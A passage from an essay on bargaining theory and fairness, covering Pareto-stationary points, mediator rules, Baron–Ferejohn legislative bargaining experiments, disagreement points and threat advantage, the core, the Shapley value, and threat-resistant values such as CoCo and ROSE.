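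With smooth costs, an efficient point in the interior of the set of options is always Pareto-stationary, but whether a Pareto-stationary point is efficient depends on the shape of the costs. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof that it is weakly efficient if the costs are convex, which means that an agent's cost at a point between two decisions is never more than the corresponding average of its costs at those decisions. At a Pareto-stationary point, some weighted average of the agents' costs is flat. This average is also convex, so the point minimizes it. A decision that was better for every agent would make the average lower, so no such decision exists.

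*Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method* (2020) adds that the point is fully efficient if every agent's cost is strictly convex, meaning that the cost at any point between two others is less than the corresponding weighted average of their costs. To see why strictness matters, suppose agent 1's cost is *x*² and agent 2's cost is the same for every *x*. Every *x* is then Pareto-stationary, because we can put all the weight on agent 2, but only *x* = 0 is efficient.

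Without convexity, a Pareto-stationary point can be bad for everyone. Two climbers who are roped together and both want to get as high as possible can get stuck on a minor peak, where every small step takes them both down, though there may be a much higher peak nearby. Even the lowest point of a valley is Pareto-stationary, because the ground there is flat to first order.

### A procedure that stops where it starts

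Gupta and colleagues show that a stationary point can be efficient and still very unfair. Two agents choose a number *x* between 0 and 1. Agent 1's loss is *x*² and agent 2's is (*x* − 1)², so agent 1 wants 0 and agent 2 wants 1. If they don't agree, each has a loss of 1.

The gradients are 2*x* and 2(*x* − 1). With weights of 1 − *x* and *x*, they always cancel:

(1 − *x*) · 2*x* + *x* · 2(*x* − 1) = 0.

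Every point from 0 to 1 is therefore Pareto-stationary. Each is also efficient, because moving *x* closer to what one agent wants moves it further from what the other wants. At 0.9, agent 1's cost is 0.81 and agent 2's is 0.01. Compared with no agreement, agent 1 gains 0.19 and agent 2 gains 0.99.

Suppose a mediator knows which way each agent would like to move but not how much the agent cares. This can happen when people know which of two options they prefer but can't put a number on either, or don't want to reveal one. The simplest procedure is to represent each agent's preferred direction by an arrow of length 1, add up the arrows and take a small step in the resulting direction. In the example, agent 1's arrow is always −1 and agent 2's is always +1, so they add up to zero and the procedure stops wherever it starts, for example at 0.9.

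The procedure gives both agents the same influence over every step. It also satisfies the symmetry condition of Gupta and colleagues, because the order in which the mediator lists the agents makes no difference. But the example has a stronger symmetry, since reversing the interval swaps the agents and leaves the problem unchanged. Any rule that treats the agents alike and picks one outcome from the problem alone must therefore choose ½. The procedure can end at 0.9 only because it also uses a starting point, and nothing here justifies starting at 0.9, which the mediator's software might have picked at random.

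Requiring every change to benefit both agents doesn't help. Gupta and colleagues discuss two earlier procedures of this kind, and both would also stop immediately, since no such change exists. Using the full gradients would help, because their sum, 4*x* − 2, is zero only at ½. But this procedure minimises the total cost, so it needs the common scale that the mediator was trying to avoid.

*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) uses nearly the same example and calls such points "conflict equilibria". It contrasts them with points where every objective is stationary on its own. That stricter condition can't settle a bargaining problem like this one, because no *x* is best for both agents. The mediator needs some other reason to choose between 0.9 and ½.

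### Weighting each direction by distance

Gupta and colleagues propose to multiply each agent's arrow by the distance between the current decision and that agent's best point. An agent far from what it wants then has more influence over the next step. In the example, agent 1's distance is *x* and agent 2's is 1 − *x*, so a step of size α leads from *x* to

*x* + α[(1 − *x*) − *x*] = *x* + α(1 − 2*x*).

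With α = ¼, a procedure that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.7, 0.6, and then 0.55, halving its distance from ½ at each step.

The mediator needs only directions and best points, so restating an agent's costs without changing the ranking of decisions doesn't change the result. The Nash and equal-fractions rules guarantee this only for changes of unit and zero. Suppose agent 1's cost becomes *x*⁴ instead of *x*². Agent 1 still prefers smaller numbers, but the cost of intermediate values now looks lower. The Nash rule maximises (1 − *x*⁴)(1 − (*x* − 1)²), so the result moves from ½ to about 0.60. The equal-fractions rule requires *x*⁴ = (1 − *x*)², which moves the result to about 0.62. Both changes hurt agent 1, who would do better to exaggerate. Reporting a cost of *x* would move the result to about 0.42 under the Nash rule and 0.38 under the equal-fractions rule. The direction-based rule gives ½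 in every case.

Ignoring such changes is an advantage if the numbers are guesses or exaggerations. But *x*² and *x*⁴ can also represent different attitudes to risk, as in the example of the European Union's tariff. If agent 1 really has the second attitude, the Nash rule's outcome changes because of a real fact about agent 1 that the direction-based rule ignores.

Gupta and colleagues tested the rules on two groups of five simulated agents in a square. Each agent preferred to be near the centre, near its own group and at some distance from the other group. The Nash, equal-fractions and direction-based rules all produced reasonable formations. The researchers then squared one group's costs while keeping their signs, which left each agent's ranking of formations the same. The Nash and equal-fractions rules now produced skewed formations that favoured the group whose costs had been squared,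 while the direction-based rule still produced a balanced one.

This illustrates the theory, but it is a single set-up, and the researchers judged fairness by looking at the formations. The test of equal fractions was also imperfect because, according to the appendix, the program rewarded equal improvements instead of equal fractions of the best possible improvement. These are the same when the groups' best possible improvements are equal, but squaring one group's costs makes those improvements unequal.

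### What the distances measure

The direction-based rule compares distances between decisions instead of comparing the agents' costs. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because all the agents share a set of decisions, while their costs may be on unrelated scales. But even with a shared set of decisions, the same distance can matter more to one agent than to another. For example, if *x* is the location of a post office on a road, and agent 1 walks there while agent 2 drives, a location halfway between their homes is much less convenient for agent 1.

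The distances also depend on how one describes the decision. Suppose two neighbours are planning a square pond with sides of up to 10 metres. One wants no pond and the other wants the largest possible. If the mediator measures the pond by side length, the rule chooses a side of 5 metres, which gives an area of 25 square metres. If the mediator measures it by area, the rule chooses 50 square metres, which means a side of about 7.1 metres, even though the neighbours and their preferences are the same. When several issues are at stake, such as a price and a delivery date, even measuring time in hours instead of days can change the result.

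When *x* is a single number and each agent's cost falls steadily towards its best point, the rule chooses the average of the agents' best points. An agent therefore can't shift the outcome by exaggerating how strongly it feels, but it can by misreporting what it wants. If agent 1 wants 0 and agent 2 wants 0.6, the rule chooses 0.3. If agent 2 pretends to want 1, the rule chooses 0.5, which is much closer to what agent 2 really wants.

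Removing options that the agents would not have chosen can also change the outcome. Suppose the agents can no longer choose anything above 0.6 in the original example. Agent 2's best available point is then 0.6, so the rule chooses 0.3, although ½ is still possible. The Nash rule would stay at ½, and the equal-fractions rule would move to about 0.44. Gupta and colleagues prove that their rule is independent of irrelevant alternatives when it has only one resting point, but they assume that all efficient decisions lie in the interior of the set of options. A limit at 0.6 violates that assumption.

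In larger problems, the starting point may again determine which agents do well, because the procedure may have several resting points. Gupta and colleagues prove that it converges to the set of its resting points if the costs are smooth and strongly convex, which is stricter than strictly convex, but they don't prove that the set contains only one point.

The rule can still be useful. A mediator who doesn't know how strong the agents' preferences are has to rely on some other measure, and distance is sometimes a sensible one, for example when both agents walk to the post office. But someone then has to defend the choice of distance, much as a utilitarian has to defend a common scale of utility.

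### Equilibria without memory

The best-known stationary equilibrium of bargaining among several agents comes from a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A group has to divide a budget. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division and everyone votes on it. If enough members agree, the game ends. If not, the budget shrinks to a fraction δ (the discount factor) of its size, and a new round begins.

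Suppose three agents are dividing a budget, a proposal passes with two votes, and delay doesn't reduce the value of a share (δ = 1). In a stationary equilibrium, how an agent proposes and votes doesn't depend on who proposed what in earlier rounds. If the agents also treat each other alike, each expects a third of the budget whenever a new round begins, and will therefore accept a third. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers a third to one of the others, chosen at random, keeps two thirds, and gives the last agent nothing.

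These shares are consistent with the expectation of a third, because each agent is equally likely to be the proposer, the partner or the one left out, and so expects (2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 1/3. If the three agents in the machine example decided by majority in this way, the proposer would get 40 hours, its partner 20 and the third agent none. The split is efficient, and the agents agree on it in the first round.

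With *n* agents and *q* votes required, a member expects δ/*n* of the current budget if a proposal fails. The proposer buys *q* − 1 votes at that price and keeps

1 − (*q* − 1) · δ/*n*.

If three agents must agree unanimously and δ is 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.4 and the others get 0.3 each. If a majority is enough, the shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The proposer's advantage under unanimity comes entirely from the others' wish to avoid delay, so it disappears as δ approaches 1. Under majority rule, the proposer also benefits from the others' fear of exclusion, and that advantage remains even when δ is close to 1. In a majority-rule assembly of 101 patient members, the proposer gets just over half the budget, 50 members get about 1% each and 50 get nothing.

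The result depends heavily on the assumption that strategies ignore the past. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of this research, notes that without this assumption, any division can be an equilibrium when the group is large enough and patient enough. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, a set of notes on the model, states that this holds if there are at least five members and δ is between (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* − 1)) and 1. For five members, that means a δ above 7/8. For example, the members could all expect an equal split, vote down any other proposal, and leave whoever made it out of the next one. In the same way, they could enforce a division that gives one member everything.

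Researchers usually concentrate on stationary equilibria because they are simple and give a definite prediction. Those reasons may be good ones for forecasting, but they have nothing to do with fairness. Groups often maintain fairness by remembering who took too much last time, and stationarity excludes such behaviour.

### Is an equal chance to propose enough?

One defense of the split of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 is that all three agents had the same chance of each position, so the agent left out was unlucky, like the loser of a fair coin toss. The model also gives some protection against prejudice. Suppose A and B always chose each other as partners, while C chose between them at random. A and B would then expect 0.4 each and C only 0.2. But C would accept 0.2, so A and B could each keep more by choosing C instead. Excluding an agent lowers the share it will accept, which gives others a reason to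 include it.

Chance isn't needed to treat the agents equally, because a budget is divisible and each agent could take a third. In Diamond's example, the government needed a coin toss because the good was indivisible. This objection is stronger than the usual one, that equal prospects don't make up for unequal results.

If the agents dislike risk, they would all prefer this. Suppose each agent's utility is the square root of its share, and let *s* be the share that the proposer offers a partner. Rejecting the offer leads to an equal chance of √(1 − *s*), √*s* and 0, so the partner is indifferent when

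√*s* = [√(1 − *s*) + √*s*]/3.

This means that √(1 − *s*) = 2√*s*, so *s* is 1/5. The proposer now keeps 4/5, because the others are more afraid of being left out and accept a smaller share in return for their votes. Before the draw, each agent's expected utility is about 0.45, compared with about 0.58 under an equal split. The procedure is therefore worse for all three agents in advance than an equal split, even though it treats them equally and its result is efficient once a proposer has been drawn.

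The defence also depends on the draw being fair. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, explain that Baron and Ferejohn knew real legislatures don't usually pick proposers at random, but used equal chances as a benchmark because they give every member the same power to propose. In practice, a particular person often holds the position of proposer. Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, mention that the head of the US Senate's appropriations committee has often steered a disproportionate amount of money to their own district. The defence doesn't apply to people from other districts, because they didn't have an equal chance.

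As with the utilitarian rule, the defence is stronger if the same agents meet often and the roles actually rotate. But if the agents keep track of their luck and compensate anyone who has been left out, they are no longer playing stationary strategies.

### How people divide the money

Laboratory experiments can show whether people produce these outcomes and what they will accept, but not whether the outcomes are fair. Frechette and colleagues had groups of five students divide 25 dollars by majority vote, with a δ of 0.8. In the stationary equilibrium, the proposer gets 17 dollars, two partners get 4 dollars each and the other two members get nothing. Each session had up to 15 elections, and students got new identity numbers each time so that nobody could reward or punish a particular person later.

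At first, many proposals were close to equal. In the first two elections, only 11% of proposals gave the two worst-off members a combined 2 dollars or less, but this rose to 73% in the last two. The proposers who gave those members so little kept about 10 dollars for themselves, far below the predicted 17. They had good reason not to keep more, because voters rejected every offer below 4 dollars and accepted nearly every offer of at least 5.

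Voters in a group of five insisted on roughly an equal share, five dollars, for themselves but paid little attention to what the worst-off members received. A division such as $10, $7.50, $7.50, $0 and $0 gives a majority at least that much. The votes in its favour don't show that the whole group thought it fair, since the two members who got nothing voted against it.

In a second experiment with 25 elections, Frechette and colleagues added a graduate student who followed a computer algorithm to make increasingly greedy proposals. By the last three elections, the average proposer asked for about 12 dollars. But the partners rejected the student's proposal every time it gave them the predicted 4 dollars or nearly that, so more practice alone would probably not have led to the predicted shares.

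In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg compared majority and unanimity rule. Groups of three students at Oxford divided 20 pounds, with a δ of 0.9. The table gives the results of both studies for experienced participants, except in the last row, which covers all periods. In the first three rows, being left out means getting a dollar or less.

| Experiment | Predicted share of the proposer | Share proposers asked for | Proposals that left someone out |
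|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, majority, no amendments (Frechette and colleagues) | 68% | 36–40% | 69% |
| The same with greedy proposals and more practice | 68% | 48% | at least 78% |
| Five people, majority, amendments allowed | 52% | 24–28% | 48% |
| Three people, majority (Miller and Vanberg) | 69–70% | about 60% when leaving someone out | 78% |
| Three people, unanimity | 38–40% | 31–40% | almost none |

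The model thus predicts who gets left out better than it predicts how much the proposer takes. In Miller and Vanberg's majority groups, equal three-way splits made up about half of the first proposals but fewer than 15% of those in the last ten periods. Under unanimity, nearly every proposer offered each of the others at least 30%. Some of these proposers may have cared about fairness, but they also needed every vote, and concern for fairness didn't last in the majority groups, where proposers could do without one vote.

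Letting another member propose an amendment before the vote made divisions more equal in experiments by Frechette and colleagues. However, the theoretical case for amendments may be weaker than it seemed. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) analyse a class of stationary equilibria in which amendments lead to longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

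Proposers might have taken less than predicted partly because they didn't know how little others would accept. Agranov and Tergiman tested this by letting groups of five exchange messages before the proposal. In equilibrium, the proposer would get 170 of 250 tokens. With messages, proposers got close to that amount, because the other members competed for a place in the majority by offering to accept less. Communication can therefore make an outcome less equal when some agents are dispensable. Tremewan and Vanberg removed the fixed order of proposals and votes, and most of their three-person games still ended with a majority no larger than necessary.

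Unanimity protects everyone from exclusion, but it may cause delay. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that, for this reason, rational people who don't yet know their position might prefer a weaker voting rule. Miller and Vanberg's results support the premise that unanimity causes delay. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule but only 70% under unanimity. Under unanimity, participants were also more likely to reject an offer of 31% or less, probably because they didn't risk getting nothing in the next round.

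In this experiment, a failed proposal destroyed a tenth of the money, so first-round failures would cost about 3% of the total on average under unanimity and 1.3% under majority rule. Most people who didn't know their position would probably give up the difference, less than 2% of the total, for unanimity's protection against a large risk of getting nothing.

Requiring unanimity could have greater drawbacks in other settings, though they don't seem to grow quickly with the size of the group. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that delays under unanimity were equally common in groups of three and seven. Free communication reduced these delays and made the divisions more equal, since the members mostly sent public messages and talked about fairness. But when every second of discussion made the talks more likely to collapse, groups that needed unanimity talked for longer and failed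 more often, especially if some members would get more than others when the talks failed.

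## Unfair starting points and outside options

An agent who would do well without a deal can usually get better terms in one. So far A, B and C have mostly had nothing to fall back on, but real bargainers often have unequal fallbacks, such as savings or a better offer elsewhere. Even an impartial rule can turn such an advantage into a larger share of the agreement.

### A second machine for A

Suppose a neighbour will lend A another machine if the talks fail, and A would get 120 from it. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0, 0) to (120, 0, 0). The feasible set stays the same, because the neighbour lends the machine only if there is no agreement.

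The Nash rule now maximises (6*a* − 120) · 3*b* · 2*c*, which equals 36(*a* − 20)*bc*. The product is largest when *a* − 20, *b* and *c* are equal, so A gets 33⅓ hours while B and C get 13⅓ each. Under the egalitarian rule, everyone gains the same amount *g* over the disagreement point. That takes 20 + *g* hours in total, so *g* is 40.

| Rule | Utilities without the second machine | Utilities with it | Hours with it (A-B-C) |
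|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 360, 0, 0 | 360, 0, 0 | 60-0-0 |
| Nash, equal-fractions | 120, 60, 40 | 200, 40, 26.7 | 33.3-13.3-13.3 |
| Egalitarian | 60, 60, 60 | 160, 40, 40 | 26.7-13.3-20 |

All these rules except the utilitarian one first give A 20 hours to match the second machine, then divide the other 40 among the agents in the same proportions as before. B and C each lose a third of their utility because of a machine that nobody will use. The utilitarian division stays the same, but B and C already got nothing under it.

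As a forecast, this may exaggerate A's advantage. In standard models of two patient bargainers who take turns making offers, an outside option affects the outcome only if it is worth more than staying. If the same holds for three bargainers, the second machine does not affect the outcome. The 20-20-20 split already gives A 120, so B and C need not take A's threat to leave seriously.

By signing, A gives up an alternative worth 120, so it has no reason to sign unless it gets at least 20 hours. But how strong a moral claim A has to the extra hours depends on how it came to have that alternative. A might have looked after the neighbour's garden for years, might just live next door, or might have talked the neighbour out of lending the machine to C. The disagreement point is (120, 0, 0) in all three cases, so any given bargaining rule gives the same answer in each.

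### A fair rule applied to an unfair start

Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. A person has a threat advantage if failing to agree would hurt them less than it would hurt the other side.

Sen made a similar objection to bargaining rules in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). When unemployment is high, workers may accept extremely low wages because the alternative is hunger. Even if a rule divides the gains from the contract symmetrically between workers and employers, we could still say that the employers exploited the workers' weak position.

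An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a worker would produce 100 a day for a firm. Without a contract, the worker would earn 10 from odd jobs and the firm would make 50 by hiring someone less skilled. The contract adds 40 to their combined income, so an equal split of the gain gives the worker a wage of 30, which is 10 plus half of 40. Now suppose the government introduces an unemployment benefit of 40, which replaces the odd jobs. The contract then adds only 10, and an equal split gives a wage of 45, which is 50% higher for the same job under the same rule.

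A defender of bargaining theory can say that a rule for dividing gains was never meant to correct poverty, and that the remedy is the unemployment benefit. That seems right, but a defender who says this concedes Sen's point. Showing that the rule is fair is then not enough to show that a wage of 30 is fair.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

The best-known example of the problem comes from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who set out in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) to show that game theory could settle a practical moral dispute. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in neighbouring flats with thin walls. Each has one free hour a day, always at the same time (review in The Spectator, 1955).

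Each man would most like to play while the other is silent. They differ about the two bad outcomes. Luke would rather have silence than both of them playing at once, and Matthew would rather have the din. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives these utilities, with Luke's first:

| | Matthew silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke silent | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
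| Luke plays | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

Braithwaite assumed that Luke and Matthew would both play without an agreement, so the disagreement point is (0, 1/9). This is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, which gives Matthew the threat advantage.

Suppose they agree that Luke plays on a fraction *x* of the evenings and Matthew on the rest. Luke's gain is (1 + *x*)/2 and Matthew's is (8 − 7*x*)/9. The Nash rule gives Luke only one evening in fourteen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* reports. The equal-fractions rule gives him 4/11 of the evenings, and equal gains give him 7/23 if we treat the two men's units as comparable.

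Braithwaite also wanted equal gains, but he derived the common scale from the game itself. A player's prudential strategy guarantees him as much as he can secure whatever the other does. His counter-prudential strategy keeps the other's utility as low as possible. Braithwaite assumed that a switch from the first strategy to the second, while the other man stays prudential, benefits each of them equally. With the utilities in the table, one unit for Matthew then counts as much as 1.2 units for Luke. Equal gains require

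(1 + *x*)/2 = 1.2 · (8 − 7*x*)/9,

so *x* is 17/43. Braithwaite therefore recommended that Luke play on 17 evenings out of 43 and Matthew on 26.

It is hard to see why those two switches should be equally good for the two men. Braithwaite supported the assumption mainly with geometrical arguments about symmetry, which would probably not persuade the pianist to accept nine fewer evenings than his neighbour.

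Rawls's criticism would apply even if the scale were correct. Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the din less, which has no obvious connection with how much he ought to play. One might even expect the man who minds it more to get more protection from it. Rawls asked what would happen if Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke played. Matthew would then lose nothing if the talks failed, so he could play as often as he liked, and this would count as fair under the analysis. Rawls concluded that the analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point, and that no theory of bargaining could supply one by taking people's circumstances and preferences as given.

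### Advantages and threats

Having a good alternative is different from threatening to hurt someone. To compare the two, let A and B share the 60 hours without C. If neither has anything to fall back on, the Nash rule gives each 30 hours, for utilities of (180, 90).

If A can borrow the second machine, the disagreement point is (120, 0), and the Nash rule gives A 40 hours and B 20. Their utilities are 240 and 60.

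Now suppose that A has no second machine but can smash a tool that is worth 60 to B. A would gain nothing by smashing it. The disagreement point is (0, −60), so the Nash rule maximises 6*a* · (3*b* + 60). This again gives A 40 hours and B 20, so being able to break B's tool helps A exactly as much as having a second machine to use.

Threats are even more profitable when the agents can pay each other and split the gains equally. Let *M* be the largest total they can reach and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be their payoffs if talks fail. Agent 1 then gets

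*d*₁ + (*M* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = *M*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Agent 1 therefore gains 50 cents for each dollar it can threaten to make agent 2 lose, even if carrying out the threat would earn agent 1 nothing. If both agents choose their threats with this in mind, the result is the CoCo value (short for cooperative–competitive), which the computer scientist Adam Kalai and the economist Ehud Kalai introduced in 2013. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, objects that the CoCo value encourages everyone to invent ever nastier ways to hurt others. If an agent discovers an action that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, it can demand 500 dollars for not taking it.

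Diffractor's first remedy was to count a fallback only if each side's part in it is its best response to the other's, because that is what each side would really do if the talks failed. A would still use the second machine because doing so benefits A, so that advantage counts. If smashing the tool takes any effort, A would not bother once the talks had failed, so the threat is excluded.

The test also casts doubt on Braithwaite's starting point, because neither man would choose to play while the other is playing. Matthew, for example, gets 2/9 by keeping quiet while Luke plays and only 1/9 by joining in. One fallback that does pass the test has Luke play on 9/10 of the evenings and Matthew on 5/8, at random and independently. It is worth 3/8 to Luke and 1/5 to Matthew, and starting from it, the Nash rule gives Luke about 39% of the evenings instead of 7%.

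But other fallbacks also pass the test. One is for Matthew to always play and Luke to always stay silent, since each is the best response to the other. This outcome is already efficient, so Luke would have nothing left to bargain for. Diffractor acknowledges that the test often allows many fallbacks and gives no principled way to choose among them. It is also unclear how to apply the test to three or more agents, since a group's prospects depend on whether the others cooperate or fight among themselves.

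One commenter disputed the whole approach, arguing that agents can choose their policies in advance and that a policy of carrying out threats may benefit an agent because others then give in. This is a good reason to expect threats, but it doesn't justify an arbitrator in rewarding them.

### Mutual advantage or impartiality

Brian Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) contrasts two ideas of what justice is for. Under justice as mutual advantage, just terms are those that self-interested people have reason to accept and keep, given what they could get without an agreement. Under justice as impartiality, just terms are those that people could reasonably accept whatever their position, and people keep them because they want to act in ways they can justify to others. A's second machine matters under mutual advantage but may not matter at all under impartiality.

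The main argument for mutual advantage is that terms which ignore bargaining strength will not last. If an arbitrator imposes 10-20-30, A gets 60 and will leave for the second machine. This is a serious practical reason to give A at least 120, but it does not justify the larger amount A gets under the bargaining rules. A would have no reason to leave an agreement worth 121, so the argument does not support giving A 200.

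Terms based on bargaining strength can also be unstable. If the neighbour sells the second machine halfway through the week, B and C have good reason to reopen the agreement, but they might keep to it if they had accepted the terms as fair.

Barry also objects that mutual advantage gives people no reason to include someone who can neither add to the joint product nor disrupt it, as may be true of a severely disabled person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that if the disagreement point reflects the parties' relative strength in a state of nature, there is very little room for redistribution. It describes this result as unsatisfactory by any minimal standard of impartiality or equality.

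Gauthier tried to keep mutual advantage while removing some unfair starting points. His proviso, adapted from John Locke's account of property, forbids improving your own position through interaction that leaves someone else worse off than they would have been in your absence, except where this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off yourself. The agents then apply his concession rule from a starting point that excludes any gains the proviso forbids.

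In the two-agent example, the proviso rules out the threat to smash B's tool, because B would still have the tool if A did not exist. The disagreement point returns to (0, 0), and the split of hours returns to 30-30. The proviso does not affect the second machine unless A got it at B's expense.

Gauthier defended the proviso by asking who would keep an agreement made without it. He imagined masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides seem to gain, since the masters save the cost of guards and the slaves escape the whip. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep terms they accepted only to avoid being whipped.

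The argument works when the stronger side gives up its power as part of the deal. If the masters keep their weapons, the freed slaves still have a reason to comply, and it is unclear why purely self-interested masters should accept the proviso. The proviso then seems more like a moral constraint on the bargain than a result of it. It also does little for Sen's workers, because a wage of 30 does not violate it if the employer did not cause their poverty.

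Another approach replaces the actual starting point with an equal split of the resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as very natural to require that nobody end up worse off than under an equal split when people divide goods that none of them produced. People can still trade after the equal split. Suppose two people have ten morning hours and ten evening hours to share, and one can use only the morning hours and the other only the evening hours. An equal split gives each of them five useful hours, and by trading they can each get ten.

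In the machine example with three agents, the equal split is 20-20-20, which is already efficient. If A has the second machine, this split gives A exactly what it could get without a deal, so A gains nothing by agreeing. An equal starting point is also much less attractive if one agent built the machine, because that agent must then hand over two thirds of its own work before the bargaining begins.

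### Can a deal that benefits everyone wrong someone?

In a 1903 English case, a ship was drifting towards another in a harbour, and its captain asked a tug for help. The tug's master answered "£1,000 or no rope". The captain agreed because the ship was worth far more. The court later set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200.

Both sides were better off with the agreement than without it. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer used such cases to argue that exploitation can benefit both sides. On his account, the tug's master takes unfair advantage of the captain even though the captain consents and gains.

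This view faces a well-known puzzle. Suppose, unlike in many real rescues, that the tug's master has no duty to help. The master may then sail past and leave the captain with a wreck. Helping for £1,000 would be better for both of them, so how can helping on such harsh terms be morally worse than not helping at all? Philosophers call the claim that it cannot be worse the non-worseness claim, and some have used it to defend sweatshops and high prices after disasters.

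Being free to refuse to help doesn't make every way of helping acceptable. The philosopher Joe Horton (2017) described two children who are about to be crushed in a collapsing building. You can save one or both, and either way your arms will be crushed. It seems permissible to do nothing, given how badly you would be hurt. Yet it would be wrong to save only one child, although this is better for that child than doing nothing and no worse for the other.

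This comparison only partly supports Wertheimer. You could save the second child without any extra sacrifice, whereas the tug's master gives up money by charging a lower fee. So the example shows that a beneficial act can be wrong, but not what price would be fair. To judge the price, we need a benchmark, such as what tugs charge when a captain has time to ask several of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a different kind of benchmark proposed by the economist John Roemer, who defined exploitation as an undue advantage that results from an unequal distribution of assets. By this definition, the tug's master might be innocent if competitors charged the same, while an employer who paid the normal wage could be exploiting workers who own nothing.

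Even if a deal wrongs someone, banning it may leave that person worse off. If the law forbids the wage of 30 and the firm hires someone else, the worker is back to earning 10. Raising the worker's fallback avoids this problem, and a minimum wage can too if the firm would still prefer to hire the worker.

### When some of the agents can leave together

In the machine example, nothing happens unless everyone agrees. When subgroups can also make deals, they can fall back on those deals if the full group doesn't agree. Suppose A, B and C can earn 120 together, A can earn 90 with either B or C, and every other group earns nothing. The agents can divide the money as they like.

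Equal shares of 40 now fail. A and B would block the agreement, because it gives them 80 between them and they could earn 90 by themselves. The core is the set of divisions that no group can block in this way, so every group gets at least what it could earn on its own. Since A and B must get at least 90 together, C can get at most 30, and the same limit applies to B. A therefore gets at least 60, and the most equal division in the core is 60-30-30. The core also includes the most unequal division, 120-0-0.

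The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives a single division. The agents join the group one at a time, and each gets the amount it adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. A arrives first in a third of the orders and adds nothing, second in a third and adds 90, and last in a third and adds 120, so it gets 70. B adds 90 in the one order out of six where it arrives second, after A, and 30 in the third of the orders where it arrives last. Otherwise it adds nothing, so it gets 15 + 10 = 25. C also gets 25.

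This division is in the core, but the Shapley value isn't always. *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints* (Dutta and Ray, 1989) gives an example in which A can earn as much with either partner as with both. If that amount is 90, the only division in the core is 90-0-0, because if B or C gets anything, A and the other partner can drop them and share what they would have received. The Shapley value is 60-15-15, so it is outside the core.

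Being indispensable thus earns an agent more, but whether that is fair may depend on why the agent is indispensable. A larger share may reward years of training if A is the only one who has learned to run the machine, but not if A is indispensable because a friend in the licensing office gave A the only permit. The groups' earnings are the same in both cases.

Some of A's advantage also comes from competition between B and C. Suppose that A and B start out earning 90 together and take 45 each. Then C arrives and total earnings rise to 120. Under the Shapley value, A's share rises from 45 to 70, although A is doing nothing new, and B's falls from 45 to 25 because C can now take B's place. If B and C form a union and bargain as one party, neither A nor the union can earn anything alone, so they split the 120 equally and A's share drops to 60. Merging helps the weaker agents here, unlike in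 the Harsanyi paradox, because A can no longer threaten to replace one with the other.

Dutta and Ray show that the usual reply, that an unfairly low share would make A leave with B, depends on what happens after the two leave. In their model, people believe in equality but act selfishly, and the same egalitarian rule applies to every group that breaks away. If A and B leave together, they have to split their 90 equally, so A gets 45. A therefore has no reason to leave a division such as 46-37-37, even though it is outside the core because it gives A and B only 83 together.

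| Division (A-B-C) | Can A and one partner earn more alone? | Would both gain if they then shared equally? |
|---|---|---|
| 40-40-40 | yes | yes |
| 46-37-37 | yes | no |
| 60-30-30 | no | no |
| 70-25-25 | no | no |

There is no most equal division of this kind, since A must get more than 45 but any amount above 45 is enough. Dutta and Ray prove that a most equal division always exists in convex games, where an agent adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller group within it. In those games it is also in the core and is more equal than any other division in the core. So A's ability to leave justifies a large share only if the agents who leave with A will also accept unequal terms.

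### Rules that reward threats less

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), a way of dividing gains that is less sensitive to threats. Suppose B must choose one of three actions, and all A can do is pay B.

| B's action | Payoff of B | Payoff of A |
|---|---|---|
| B's favourite | 41 | 0 |
| Helpful | 30 | 50 |
| Harmful | 40 | −100 |

The helpful action has the largest total, 80, so the agents should choose it and divide that total through payments. Under the CoCo value, B threatens the harmful action and gets 110, while A gets −30. If the fallback has to be what B would really do, B can threaten only its favourite action. An equal split of the gain then gives B 60.5 and A 19.5.

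A weakness of this second method is that B could gain a lot by developing a slight taste for hurting A. If the harmful action were worth 41.01 to B instead of 40, B would genuinely prefer it to any other action, and B's payoff would rise from 60.5 to about 110.5.

Under the ROSE value, A pays B just enough to make up for B giving up its favourite action. B gets 41 and A gets 39. If B values the harmful action at 41.01, B gets 41.01, so a slight preference for the harmful action earns B only one cent more.

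When both agents have actions to choose from, the ROSE value averages the outcomes of the two orders in which they could take the initiative. The agent with the initiative picks an action, assuming the other will reply in its own interest. It demands as much as it could get by giving the other just enough to cooperate, and the other keeps the rest of the largest possible total. With more agents, the average covers all the orders, as in the Shapley value.

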